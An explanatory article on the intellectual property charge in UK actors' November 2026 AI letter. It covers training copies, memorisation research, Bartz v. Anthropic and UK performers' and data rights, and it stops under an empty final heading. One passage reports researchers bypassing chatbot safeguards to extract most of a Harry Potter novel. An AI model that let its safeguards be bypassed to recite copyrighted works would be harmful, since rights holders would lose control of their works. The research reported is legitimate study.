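# The intellectual property charge against technology companies in the UK actors' November 2026 AI letter

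## What did the actors' letter say about intellectual property?

Equity is the British trade union for actors, comedians, dancers, designers, directors, stage managers and other creative workers. The Morning Star's *Equity urges members to vote to protect them from AI abuses* puts its membership at 50,000. In November 2026 the union published an open letter asking Lisa Nandy, the UK's Culture Secretary, for new legal rights against AI-generated copies of people. Its signatories, including Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and Cate Blanchett, also accused AI companies of stealing artistic works to build their products.

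Both the request and the accusation concern generative AI models, which are programs that produce text, images, sound or video after learning patterns from very many examples. Developers train a model by running the examples through it and adjusting its numerical weights. The accusation of theft concerns the use of scripts, films and recordings as examples, because somebody usually owns the copyright in them, meaning the right to control their copying and certain other uses. The request concerns what people do with a finished model, such as making a digital replica, which is an AI-generated imitation of a real person's face, body, voice or manner. The press mostly calls this a deepfake. The signatories want "personality rights", which would let people control the use of their likeness, voice, mannerisms and movements.

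### How the letter came about

Equity started its "Stop AI Stealing the Show" campaign in 2022 (according to the law firm Lewis Silkin, 2023), four years before the letter. The demand for personality rights is more recent, but delegates at the union's annual conference had already backed it in 2025, according to the Morning Star's *Creatives need a ‘regime of personality rights’ to protect them against AI*. That December, Equity balloted its film and television members on whether they would refuse digital scanning on set.

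Nandy had heard the request before the letter reached her. On 30 September 2026 she promised the Labour Party conference that she would "tackle abusive and non-consensual images", and Equity (2026) responded the same day with a call for personality rights. Its general secretary, Paul W Fleming, said that performers were at high risk because recordings of their work are so widely available. Three weeks later Equity (2026) published a survey of more than 2,100 members in which 91% supported personality rights. Among those whose voice or likeness had already been digitally captured, only 13% felt confident that they would know about the later uses and be happy with them. The union was surveying its own members about its own policy, so the 91% doesn't show what the wider public thinks.

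The letter is on a Megaphone UK petition page, *Protect Performers*, where a log shows the tenth signature on the afternoon of 19 November. Signatures came slowly at first. On 23 November the count rose from 500 to 1,000 in about 15 minutes, perhaps because Equity had just written to its members, and it reached 5,000 on the morning of 25 November. Most of the press coverage came on 30 November, which was also the last day for Equity members to vote on a new agreement with Pact, the film and television producers' trade body. AI terms were a central part of that agreement.

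### Who signed, and how many

Reports of the number of signatories run from about two dozen to more than six thousand, because reporters counted different things.

The News International's *Why are British actors angry over AI companies?* (2026) lists 25 names. Eleven of them hold office in the union. Fleming and the president, Lynda Rooke, come first, and Judi Dench, Adrian Lester and Imelda Staunton signed as trustees. The other fourteen include Blanchett, McKellen, Winslet, Kenneth Branagh, Olivia Colman, Brian Cox, Stephen Fry and Emma Thompson. These 25 are presumably the "more than two dozen" signatories that the Guardian reported, according to Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026). Inquisitr produced that article with AI tools from reports in the Guardian, Deadline and Variety and from Equity's announcement.

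According to the same article, Equity said more than 5,000 of its members had signed, and The A.V. Club's *British stars unite to protest AI thievery of their likenesses* (2026) repeated the figure. If that is right, about one in ten members signed. But the petition is open to the public, and its text opens on behalf of Equity's "members and supporters", so the counter on the page cannot show how many signers belong to the union. *Cate Blanchett, Kate Winslet Urge UK Government to Combat AI Deepfakes* (Bryant, 2026) refers to "6,000+ people" rather than members, which fits a petition that had passed 5,000 signatures five days earlier. *5.000 nombres del cine piden al Gobierno británico leyes que les protejan* (2026), from the Argentine site Diario de Cultura, is the least accurate, because its headline describes all the signers as names from cinema, when they also appear to include stage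 managers, comedians and members of the public.

### The text of the letter

The letter is short, and intellectual property takes up one sentence of it.

The letter opens with a request that the government "urgently introduce" personality rights to combat unauthorised and malicious digital replicas. The signatories then accuse AI companies of "industrial-scale theft of artistic works" for training and of "complete disregard" for the UK's long-standing copyright laws, which they say protect jobs, incomes and investment in their industries. All this takes 35 words, and the phrase "intellectual property" appears nowhere in the letter.

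The signatories then call digital replicas a "new threat" and attribute them to "these generative AI models". The word "these" is the only link they draw between the two complaints: the models they accuse companies of training on stolen works now produce imitations of the people who made those works. They say that anyone can generate a lifelike replica and make it do anything, and that "there are no protections in place". That last claim is too strong because, as Inquisitr points out, UK law already prohibits making or sharing fake intimate images of a person without permission. In the same article, John Enser, a copyright specialist at the law firm CMS, makes the narrower claim that performers have "no direct protections" against replicas.

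The signatories then list three harms: replicas have undermined performers' livelihoods, abusive sexualised videos of women have spread online, and deepfakes of politicians have been made to damage democracy. They give no figures or cases for any of these. Only the first harm is particular to performers, which helps to explain why the signatories want rights over "voice, mannerisms, movements and likeness" for everyone, "whether performer, politician or member of the public", so that people can prevent malicious replicas of themselves. They close with three matching aims: to protect the arts, stem online abuse and defend democracy.

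By this point the signatories no longer mention training. They do not ask for licences or payment for the works the companies took, or ask the companies to disclose which works those were.

### Where "helping themselves" comes from

The best-known phrase in the affair comes from a note by Equity below the letter on the petition page, not from the letter itself. The letter, which is addressed to a minister, Nandy, ends with the word "Signed". The note follows under a separate heading, "Why is this important?", and is written for people deciding whether to add their names. In it, Equity writes that tech companies have for some years been "helping themselves to the intellectual property and personal data" of creative workers "without the proper consent, transparency and payment". Equity then complains that nobody enforces the existing law and urges the reader to sign the petition.

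The phrase "helping themselves" probably spread so widely because link previews could show it. A web page carries a hidden description that social networks and search engines can display beneath a link, and on Megaphone UK that description is the note. Somebody who received the link from a friend could well have read the phrase before reading the letter.

TechRadar, a technology news site, then mixed up the letter and Equity's note. The headline that search engines showed for its article attributed to the open letter the claim that big tech companies have been "helping themselves to intellectual property". Those words come from the note, and the headline cut "and personal data" from the middle of Equity's phrase. The headline on the page itself, *Actors assemble to demand 'urgent' AI deepfake action*, did not mention intellectual property. The misattribution is minor, since Equity organised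 the letter and wrote the note. Leaving out the words "personal data" matters more, because data protection is a separate body of law.

The A.V. Club's headline also blends the two complaints. The letter describes artistic works as stolen, while the headline refers to "thievery of their likenesses". The article also describes Scarlett Johansson's dispute with OpenAI as "AI theft". Johansson had declined to lend her voice to an AI assistant. In 2024, OpenAI released a voice that sounded much like hers, then withdrew it after hearing from her lawyers. She objected to how the voice sounded, regardless of which recordings were used to make it.

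Most other headlines did not mention AI training. Euronews' *Judi Dench and Cate Blanchett among actors urging UK government* (2026) and Global News' *Cate Blanchett, Kate Winslet and more sign open letter against AI deepfakes* (2026) both presented the letter as a protest about deepfakes. That accurately describes what the signatories want from the government.

### What the charge consists of

Taken together, the letter and the note contain several accusations, and a reader could accept some of them and reject others.

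Both texts say that companies take creative works. The letter calls these "artistic works" and the note calls them "intellectual property", a broader term covering copyright, trade marks, patents and the separate rights that performers have in recordings of their performances. Neither "artistic works" nor "theft" has its legal meaning here. In the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, an artistic work is a picture, a sculpture, a building or a piece of craftsmanship, while scripts, novels and songs come under other headings. Theft, under the Theft Act 1968, requires an intention to deprive the owner of the property permanently, but the owner of a film still has it after a company copies it. The signatories have in mind infringement, which is copying a protected work without permission when no legal exception allows it.

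The charge of taking personal data appears only in the note, and TechRadar's shortened quotation left it out. Personal data is information about an identifiable living person, and it can include a face or a voice. The UK's data protection law, the UK GDPR, gives that person rights over it. This matters particularly to actors because a studio or broadcaster often owns the copyright in the films or programmes they appear in. An actor with no copyright to assert may still have a complaint about data.

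Equity's "consent, transparency and payment" refers to three complaints about how companies took the work: that they did not properly ask creative workers, did not tell them what had gone into the models, and did not pay them. A company could meet one of these demands without meeting the others. A developer could publish a full list of its training material and pay nobody on it, or pay a studio under a confidential licence without telling the cast. By using the word "proper", Equity also stops short of claiming that no performer ever agreed to anything. An old contract with broad wording, for example, might count as a kind of consent.

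Finally, Equity calls the enforcement of copyright and data protection law "completely lacking", which assumes that the law already forbids what the companies have done. The signatories make the same assumption when they write of "disregard" for copyright law, but they say the law offers nothing on replicas. Their request for a new statute makes sense if the law has a gap, though it would be a poor remedy for a lack of enforcement. Lawyers dispute whether UK copyright law already forbids training, and Equity offers no argument on the point in either text.

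The letter does not name a company, a model or a specific work. It accuses "AI companies", while the note accuses "tech companies", a term that could include many firms that have never trained a model. According to Inquisitr, the Guardian understood the claim to be about song lyrics, novels and TV shows in chatbots and video generators. Of these, only the TV shows contain acting, and Equity's description of its membership does not mention songwriters or novelists.

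Artists of all kinds had already been making the accusation. The New Daily's *Blanchett joins stars accusing tech companies of AI ‘theft’* (2026) reported that Blanchett had signed a different open letter in January 2026, from a movement called Stealing Isn't Innovation. Johansson, the television writer Vince Gilligan and the band REM also signed it. They too accused tech companies of "theft" of copyrighted work for training, but they addressed the companies and asked them to enter "ethical" partnerships with artists instead, which would address the complaint.

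## How does AI training use creative work, and what is known to have been used?

A developer cannot train a model on a television programme without copying it, usually several times. Some of those copies last for years and others for less than a second. Nobody seriously disputes that the early ones are copies, because they are ordinary files on a company's computers. People disagree about whether the finished model also contains the works.

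### From a broadcast to a set of weights

Nieman Lab's *Thousands of documentaries are fueling AI models* (2025) reports that a data set used by several AI companies includes subtitles from *Planet Earth II*, the BBC nature series narrated by David Attenborough. Suppose the BBC also put a two-minute clip of the series on YouTube. Developers would collect the words and the pictures in different ways.

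The subtitles reach AI developers through OpenSubtitles.org, where viewers can download subtitles for free. Somebody makes the first copy by taking the text from a DVD or a stream and uploading it. AI developers then scraped the site, using software to download its files in bulk. The Pile, a large free collection of training text released in 2020, included those files, and every company that downloaded it got another copy. Deleting one of these copies does not affect the others.

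A data set of pictures or video may hold only web addresses and captions. LAION-5B was such a list, and the British company Stability AI used parts of it to train its image generator, Stable Diffusion, according to TechnoLlama's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. A developer using such a list makes its own copies by downloading the files, such as video clips from YouTube.

The developer then has to store the clip. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, the judge, Joanna Smith, described Stability AI as storing images "locally and in cloud computing resources" (quoted in Sookman, 2025, *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*). A developer can keep a stored copy for as long as it wants, and has good reason to do so if it expects to train more models.

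Software then cleans the data by removing damaged files and duplicates, cutting the clip into shots and shrinking the frames. People or other AI models write a caption for each shot so that the new model can connect words with pictures. This produces an edited copy, which usually stays in storage beside the original.

Software then converts everything into numbers. It splits the subtitles into words or pieces of words, called tokens, and gives each one a number. Anyone with the list matching tokens to numbers can recover the exact sentences, so the numbers are also a copy of the text. A picture becomes a grid of colour values. Stable Diffusion's training images were 512 by 512 pixels, with three values per pixel, or 786,432 numbers per image. Developers often compress the grid into a smaller set of numbers from which software can rebuild a close likeness. They may save the converted files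 for reuse or repeat the conversion each time.

During training, the computer loads a batch of examples into its working memory. For the subtitles, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and software compares these probabilities with the token that actually does. The software then changes each weight slightly to make the right token more likely. For pictures and video, a common method is to add random noise to the frames and have the model estimate the noise, after which software adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The copy in working memory lasts for seconds at most, until the next batch replaces it.

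One pass over one clip changes the model's weights very little, and later examples partly undo the change. But a developer may run the same clip through the model several times, and a famous scene may be in the data hundreds of times under different file names. Once training ends, the model needs only the adjusted weights to work, so the company could delete every file from the earlier steps. Whether UK law permits any of these copies depends partly on the country where the developer made them.

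### Does the model contain the works?

In November 2025 Smith decided that Stable Diffusion's weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy" of Getty's pictures. Getty has permission to appeal. Carpmaels' *Getty v Stability AI* points out that developers train on terabytes of data and end up with gigabytes of weights, which is one reason to think Smith is right.

The figures for the sum are in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), which puts an early version of Stable Diffusion at 890 million weights and its training set at 160 million images. If each weight takes up four bytes of storage, then:

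890 million weights × 4 bytes ÷ 160 million images ≈ 22 bytes per image

That is enough space for 22 letters of plain text. An uncompressed training image is 786,432 bytes, about 35,000 times as much. No method could shrink ordinary photographs to 22 bytes each and recover them all, so the model cannot contain its whole training set.

But 22 bytes is an average, and a model need not divide its capacity equally among images. A compressed photograph of that size might take up 50 kilobytes. If the weights held nothing else, they would have room for about 71,000 such photographs, or less than 0.05% of the training set.

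For the same 2023 paper, researchers got Stable Diffusion to produce near-copies of particular training images. They concentrated on images with many duplicates in the data, because a model is orders of magnitude more likely to memorise those. Smith also found a kind of memorisation. Early versions of Stable Diffusion often produced pictures with watermarks because they had memorised the watermarks from training images, according to JD Supra's *AI models trained abroad do not infringe when deployed in the UK*. The two findings are compatible if a watermark is a pattern that the model picked up from a great many pictures. Whether either finding means that the model stores images still depends largely on what counts as storing.

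An expert for authors suing the AI company Anthropic likened training to "lossy compression", the method that makes an MP3 smaller than the original recording by discarding detail. In *The Fallacy of Compression*, Sag accepts that the term is technically accurate but thinks it is misleading. An MP3 encoder discards the same kinds of detail from every song and leaves a usable version of each. A language model retains a few works closely and most of them hardly at all, and nobody can predict exactly which. This difference is a good answer to the claim that a model contains everything in its training data, but it is less useful to a developer whose model can recite a particular book.

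Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who has represented Stability AI and Meta, is unsure how to describe even that case. He told The Atlantic for *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026) that the model might contain a copy of the book or instructions for making one on request. The difference may matter little in practice to the book's copyright owner, except that a court could order an infringing copy destroyed.

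### How much of a book can a model reproduce?

The best measurements are of books, because researchers can compare text word by word. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 200 books on 14 models whose developers had published the weights. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles.

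The researchers gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this every ten characters throughout the book, and counted a passage as memorised if the probability was at least one in a thousand. This threshold is stricter than it may sound, because even a model that gave each correct token a 90% chance would produce all 50 only about once in 200 attempts. Text that a model has never seen scores far lower. When the researchers tested a novel published after Meta had finished collecting data for its Llama 3.1 models, no passage reached even one in a quadrillion, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations.

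Most of the models had memorised very little of most of the books. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B, the larger of the two Llama 3.1 models in the study. By this measure, it had memorised about 96% of the first Harry Potter novel and 49% of *The Alchemist*, but less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over its training. Across a random sample of passages from Books3, it had memorised about 0.6%. Meta and a rights holder could therefore each cite an accurate figure that favours their side.

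In what they call an extreme case, Cooper and colleagues also got Llama 3.1 70B to produce the whole 304-page Harry Potter novel, with few differences apart from formatting and spelling. Popular books were the most likely to be reproduced, probably because the web is full of copies and quotations. If the same is true of film and television, a widely quoted speech is more likely to be reproduced than an old episode of *Panorama*.

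Commercial chatbots have safeguards against this sort of recital, but these have not always worked. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four chatbots in August and September 2025 for *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). The table shows the largest share of the same Harry Potter novel that they recovered from each.

| Model | Developer | Share of the novel recovered |
|---|---|---|
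| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 4.0% |

The researchers had to bypass the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, but not those of the other two. They tried eleven books still in copyright, and most attempts recovered no more than 10% of the text. The settings differed between models, so the table is not a ranking of the companies. All four models are now well behind the current ones, and the figures don't measure how easily a book could be extracted from newer models.

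In 2026 a different team reported that, after extra training, commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book, but Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that the method was unsound. The team counted any match of five consecutive words, while the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. They also prompted the models with detailed summaries that could give away the wording. Cooper still thinks extra training could plausibly reveal a great deal of memorised text, but published the criticism because people considering lawsuits wanted to cite the figure.

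Short matches can wrongly suggest that a model has memorised a text. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared Wikipedia passages that a model had trained on with similar passages it had never seen. The model completed ten-token stretches of the unseen text about a quarter as often as the familiar text, simply because the wording was predictable. With longer passages from books, checking what a model reproduces can instead miss memorisation. The researchers found good evidence that Llama had memorised passages it would reproduce so rarely that nobody could ever extract them by prompting it. Cooper worked on all four of these papers, so the evidence on books depends heavily on one researcher and a changing group of collaborators.

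Nobody has measured film or television in this way, but *From Gist to Verbatim* (2026) reports a small experiment in which researchers trained a video model to remember single clips, including one of a butterfly in flight. At first the model produced unrelated footage. With more training it produced a butterfly drifting across the sky, with a different wing pattern each time, and eventually it reproduced the original clip on every attempt. There was no obvious line between learning the general pattern and copying the clip. Because the model was trained on each clip in isolation, the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in commercial models trained on millions of clips.

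### Film, television and voices

The evidence that companies used film and television varies in strength. Companies have admitted some uses, often in their own research papers, and journalists have documented others. The claims in lawsuits by studios and voice actors are still allegations.

Journalists have documented the use of dialogue most thoroughly. In November 2024, Reisner reported in *There's No Longer Any Doubt That Hollywood Writing Is Powering AI* that the OpenSubtitles data covered more than 53,000 films and 85,000 television episodes. Reisner named Apple, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, Salesforce and Bloomberg among the companies that had trained on it. Bloomberg had admitted this in a paper about its language model. Nieman Lab then searched the data for documentaries and found 111 episodes of *Panorama*, the earliest from 1964, and ten of Louis Theroux's BBC specials. The BBC responded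 that using its programmes for training without permission broke its terms of service.

This is good evidence that companies took scripts but much weaker evidence that they took performances, because a subtitle file records an actor's words and not the delivery. The same is true of about 170,000 YouTube caption files in the Pile, which Willison describes as captions without the video in *Apple, Nvidia, Anthropic Used Thousands of Swiped YouTube Videos to Train AI*. Abigail Thorn, a British actor who also writes and performs the YouTube series Philosophy Tube, was among the people who objected.

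Video data sets contain faces, voices and movement. The Atlantic found 15.8 million YouTube videos from more than two million channels in data sets for AI training, according to No Film School's *Big Tech Scraped Nearly 16 Million YouTube Videos to Train AI*. Nieman Lab (2025) reported in October that more than 30,000 of the videos came from the BBC. Journalists have documented that the videos are in the data sets, but not that a company trained on each one. The Atlantic's *Search Millions of YouTube Videos Used to Train Generative AI* (2025) warns that developers may have left some of them out of training.

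The companies' own researchers have acknowledged using some of these data sets. Meta's staff wrote that they had used one, HD-VILA-100M, to develop a video generator called Make-A-Video, and ByteDance's staff reported using it for a similar system. It is harder to connect the data to any product now on sale.

The evidence against Runway, an American company that makes video generators, comes from a leaked spreadsheet. It lists thousands of YouTube channels that the company considered good sources for its Gen-3 model, with notes on what each offered. The notes on the New York Times's videos include "talking, human subjects". So Runway was looking for footage of people talking, which actors also provide. The company did not reply to Nieman Lab's questions.

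Google owns YouTube, and YouTube's rules let Google train on what people upload. CNBC reported in 2025 that Google had used some of the videos to train Gemini and its video generator, Veo 3. A broadcaster that uploads a scene has accepted those rules, but the actors in the scene may never have seen them.

In December 2024 the Writers Guild of America, the American screenwriters' union, accused tech companies of having "looted" the film studios' intellectual property and urged the studios to sue. The Star's *Google is training AI tools on YouTube videos. Creators aren't happy* (2025) reports that Disney and Universal sued the image generator company Midjourney in June 2025. That September they joined Warner Bros. Discovery in a similar case against MiniMax, a Chinese company, over its video generator, Hailuo. The studios allege that the companies copied their films and that the generators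 now produce their characters. They are suing as owners of the characters, so a win would not necessarily bring the actors anything. The studios are not opposed to the technology, since Disney was testing Runway's software in 2025.

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two American voice actors, sued the voice-generation company Lovo in New York in 2024. They allege that people working for Lovo bought recordings from them after giving false assurances about how the recordings would be used, and that Lovo then sold clones of their voices. In July 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the federal claims but allowed others to continue, including claims under New York law and for breach of contract. The judge did not decide whether the remaining claims were true.

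### Bartz v. Anthropic

In the most expensive case so far, the thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in San Francisco in 2024, accusing it of using pirated copies of their books to train its chatbot, Claude. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books. About 200,000 came from Books3, at least five million from the pirate site Library Genesis and at least two million from another, the Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic kept them in what it called a "central library", whether or not it meant to train on them. It also bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages.

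On 23 June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled separately on the different copies. He found that training Claude on the books was fair use, an American defence that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Scanning books that Anthropic had bought was also fair use, but building a permanent library of pirated books was not. The authors had not shown that Claude reproduced their books for its users, so Alsup did not have to rule on that.

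Alsup left the damages, which could have reached hundreds of billions of dollars, to a trial set for December 2025. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion instead. Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025 and later retired. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026). The settlement is the largest known in an American copyright case.

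The settlement pays about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers have claimed about 91% of them, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The number is far below seven million because many downloads were duplicates and the settlement covered only books with a timely US copyright registration. Some authors objected that the settlement was too small or left out owners who deserved a share. Martínez-Olguín rejected the objections but cut the lawyers' fees from the requested $187.5 million to about $101 million. Some authors and publishers left the settlement and are suing Anthropic separately.

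Anthropic paid the $1.5 billion because of how it got the books and because it kept them. People often describe the money as payment for training, but Alsup had already ruled that the training was lawful. On his reasoning, a company that bought one second-hand copy of each book and scanned it would have owed the authors nothing. Anthropic's deputy general counsel said that the ruling on training "remains the law today". That overstates the authority of a decision by a single trial judge, which does not bind other courts and which no appeal court reviewed before the parties settled.

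Of the cases discussed here, this one best fits Equity's phrase about companies "helping themselves", because a court found that a company had taken millions of works from pirate sites and kept them. However, the works were books, and the court applied American law.

### What outsiders cannot find out

Most developers do not publish their training data. One exception is the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, which publishes the data for its OLMo models. Cooper and colleagues used an OLMo model for their Wikipedia test because they could look up what it had trained on. For most commercial models, outsiders depend on leaks, old data sets, research papers and lawsuits.

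Even a lawsuit may not establish how much creative work was used in training. Stability AI accepted that some of Getty's pictures were in its training data, and Getty claimed that there were millions. Law360's *Getty Gets Pyrrhic Victory In UK Stability AI Case* reports that, after a full trial, Mrs Justice Smith made no finding on the number of copyright works because there was too little evidence.

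Testing a model from outside can prove that a work was in its training data, but not that it was absent. If a chatbot recites three pages of a script, its developer almost certainly trained it on that text. If it can't, the script may still have been in the training data, because models memorise only a small part of what they train on. Performances are harder to test for, because a convincing imitation of Brian Cox might come from his films, from interviews on YouTube or from a recording that a user had just uploaded.

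The public evidence is also getting old. The Pile dates from 2020 and Runway's spreadsheet from 2024 at the latest, and developers have since released several generations of models. An actor cannot check whether a company trained a current model on a particular performance, or whether it licensed the recording, took it from a pirate site or still has it. Several proposals would force developers to disclose this information. For now, only the companies can answer these questions, and their records may be incomplete.

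## Which rights in a performance belong to the actor?

Actors start with legal rights over recordings of their performances, but many transfer the most valuable of these to a producer when they take the job. They cannot sell their rights over their personal data. An actor whose scene is in a training set might therefore own nothing the developer copied, but still be entitled to ask how the developer is using images of her face.

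### Who owns a television scene?

Suppose an independent company makes a police drama for the BBC. In one scene, a detective sits in a parked car and admits to a colleague that she planted evidence, while a pop song plays on the radio. An AI developer downloads the scene to train a video generator. The table shows who would normally hold each right in the scene. Contracts vary, so the third column describes common practice.

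| Part of the scene | Who has the right at first | After the contracts | Who could sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | The writer | The production company owns it or has an exclusive licence | The writer or the production company |
| Film | The production company and the director | The production company | The production company |
| Recording of the dialogue | The production company | The production company | The production company |
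| Words and tune of the song | The songwriters | A music publisher | The publisher |
| Recording of the song | Usually a record company | The record company | The record company |
| Performance | The actor | The production company owns the rights in it, or has the actor's permission to use it | The production company if the actor transferred the rights, otherwise the actor |
| Face and voice, as personal data | The actor, though nobody owns them | The actor | The actor |

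The *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* determines who first owns copyright. A writer is the first owner of a script unless she wrote it as an employee. A film's producer and principal director are its first joint owners, but the director normally transfers her share to the production company. If the BBC had made the drama itself, it would take the production company's place. A streaming service that paid for the whole production might insist on owning all the rights.

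An actor owns none of the first five items unless she also did another job on the production. Among the letter's signatories, Kenneth Branagh also directs films, Emma Thompson writes them and Stephen Fry writes novels, so they may have copyright claims that most of the others lack.

Actors therefore have no claim over the best-documented use of television in training, which is the copying of dialogue in the OpenSubtitles files. The writer or the production company could complain about that copying.

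### What performers' rights cover

Performers' rights are in Part II of the 1988 Act, separate from copyright. They apply to plays, dance, music, readings and variety acts performed live, which includes acting in front of a camera. The detective's confession qualifies, but a press interview or a digital scan of an actor standing still probably does not. Whether scans qualify matters because, according to an open letter from actors in Televisual's *Actors call on Pact for AI protections*, producers have scanned thousands of performers on set without their informed consent.

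Under the 1988 Act, anyone who records a substantial part of a live performance without the performer's consent infringes the performer's rights. Actors cannot transfer this right during their lifetimes, but they give their consent whenever they agree to appear on screen. This right is mostly useful against bootleggers, such as an audience member who films Ian McKellen on stage.

The more important right for AI training dates from December 1996, when performers gained a "reproduction right" over copies of recordings. The 1988 Act requires their consent to copy all or any substantial part of a recorded performance, whether directly or from another copy. A later amendment extended this to transient copies. A developer that downloads the scene, edits it and loads it into a computer's memory could therefore be making several copies that need consent, subject to exceptions like those in copyright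 law.

An actor can transfer the reproduction right by signing a written agreement, and the wording determines whether she has done so. If she "assigns all performers' property rights" to the production company, the company owns the right. It can then license the scene to an AI developer without asking her, unless her contract prevents it, and she cannot sue a developer that takes the scene without a licence. If she instead "consents to the use of the performance in the programme", she keeps the right, and a developer would have difficulty arguing that her consent also covers a video generator.

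Equity's agreements with producers set many of these terms. In The Canary, the union argues that producers and other owners should not use performances for training without informed consent. It also complains that Pact has not given adequate assurances in the contract, which suggests that Equity is not confident its members can already refuse.

An actor can agree to a recording and still object to how it is used, as in the dispute over a voice called "Iona". The voice-over artist Gayanne Potter believes that the speech technology company Readspeaker made Iona from her recordings, according to STV News' *I believe my face was used to create an AI actress*. Potter says she understood the recordings were for a model to help with accessibility. About two years later, a producer told her that Iona was on a website and seemed to be available for any kind of voice work. The train operator ScotRail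 has used it for announcements. Equity is representing Potter. Readspeaker says it has a contract with her and has "comprehensively addressed her concerns".

Performers' rights also expire sooner than copyright. The 1988 Act protects a screen performance for 50 years from the end of the year in which the recording came out, so the rights in a television play first broadcast in 1972 ended in 2022. Copyright in a new film lasts until 70 years after the last of its director, writers and score composer has died. Older actors' rights in their early work may therefore have expired while somebody else still owns the copyright in the film.

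Performers also have moral rights, which stay with them whoever owns the recording. Since 2006 they have had the right to be named and the right to object if someone distorts a performance in a way that damages their reputation. These rights cover live performances and sound recordings, such as audiobooks, but not film or television. Performers can waive them in writing, and producers often ask them to.

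### Copying a recording and imitating a performance

The reproduction right protects recordings of a performance, and an imitator need not copy any. An impressionist who imitates Brian Cox's accent, timing and growl on the radio uses none of his recordings, and Cox has no performers' right that would stop the impression.

Copyright in a film has a similar limit. In Norowzian v Arks, the director Mehdi Norowzian sued over a Guinness advertisement that resembled his short film of a man dancing. In 1998 the High Court held that the advertisers had not infringed the copyright in the film itself, because they had shot their own footage and used none of his. He later lost the rest of the case.

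A developer copies recordings to train a generative AI model, but the model may then produce a scene that matches none of them. A memorised clip in the output is a copy, but a new scene with a man who looks and sounds like Cox is generally an imitation, like an impressionist's, even if it is far more convincing. A new scene can more easily infringe the rights in a script, because a new performance of the same lines still copies the words.

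John Enser, the copyright specialist at CMS, thinks performers have no direct protection against digital replicas, but he also says that somebody who makes a deepfake from an actor's voice has "probably infringed someone's IP rights", as Inquisitr reports. Those rights may belong to a film studio and not the actor. The two statements are consistent if the infringement lies in copying the recording that supplied the voice. Whether anyone's rights were infringed, and whose, would then depend on where the voice came from. Copying a clip from a film would involve a studio's copyright, while copying one from a podcast might involve only the podcaster's.

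In 2023, Stephen Fry said that somebody had cloned his voice from his readings of the Harry Potter books and used the clone to narrate a documentary without his permission. Whoever did this probably copied recordings that belonged to an audiobook company. Whether Fry also had a claim would depend on what he had signed. His moral rights would probably not have helped, because the clone spoke new words and left the original recordings unchanged.

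A studio with a good claim may still not sue, since it might prefer to license its films to the developer or buy the developer's software. If it did sue over the copying, a court could award it damages without giving the actor any control over the clone. In *Beyond Copyright*, an article for the Musicians' Union, the legal scholar Hayleigh Bosher also writes that existing UK copyright law may not be enough to deal with AI-generated voices.

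This complicates Equity's claim that tech companies have taken the intellectual property "of the creative workforce". The claim can be true of a novelist, a screenwriter who kept the copyright in a script, or an actor who gave a producer permission to use a performance but never transferred the rights. If an actor did transfer them, any property the developer took belonged to the production company. She may still lose work to the finished model, but UK law does not treat future work as something she owns. The letter is worded more carefully than the note on this point, because its signatories say that companies stole "artistic works" without saying whose they were.

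### When is a face or voice personal data?

Data protection law applies to a recording of a person, whoever owns it, if somebody could identify that person from the recording alone or by combining it with other information. An actor's face and voice in a television drama easily meet this test, because the programme usually comes with a cast list. An extra at the back of a pub scene is harder to identify, though a friend or a face-recognition program might manage it. The protection ends at death, whereas performers' rights can pass to an actor's heirs.

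The law gives extra protection to "biometric data" when a company uses it to identify people, as a face-recognition system does. A company that trains a video generator on a drama is usually not trying to identify anyone, so the ordinary rules are more likely to apply.

Data protection appeals to performers mainly because they keep those rights after signing a contract. The law firm Lewis Silkin suggests it as another route where copyright gives a performer no clear recourse, in *Equity releases AI toolkit for performers as part of its campaign* (2023). The same article describes a Hollywood proposal to pay background actors for one day and use AI replicas of them forever, although the studios disputed that account of their offer. A British actor who signed such a deal could lose her performers' rights for good, but she could still ask the studio what data it held about her.

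A company that uses personal data must have one of the lawful bases in the UK GDPR. Three of them could matter here:

- **Consent** has to be specific and informed, and the actor can withdraw it. A developer that scraped the scene from the web never asked for it.
- **Contract** can justify what a production company needs to do in order to film, edit and broadcast the drama. A developer that has no contract with the actor cannot use it.
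- **Legitimate interests** allows a company to use data without consent if it has a legitimate purpose, needs the data for that purpose, and does not override the interests of the people concerned.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, concluded in December 2024 that legitimate interests was the only lawful basis realistically available to developers who train generative models on scraped data. A developer would still have to explain why it could not have licensed the material instead, and weigh its own interests against those of people who did not know it was using their data. An actor could argue that she expected viewers to watch her scene but did not expect a company to use it to build a cheaper substitute for actors. The developer could reply that one scene among millions has almost no effect on her. It is hard to say which argument a court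 would prefer.

The UK GDPR requires companies to process personal data lawfully, and ICO guidance gives copyright infringement as an example of what can make processing unlawful. If a developer infringed a studio's copyright by copying a film, the actors in it might be able to cite that infringement in their own data protection complaint, even though they own no part of the film.

### What a company must tell an actor who asks

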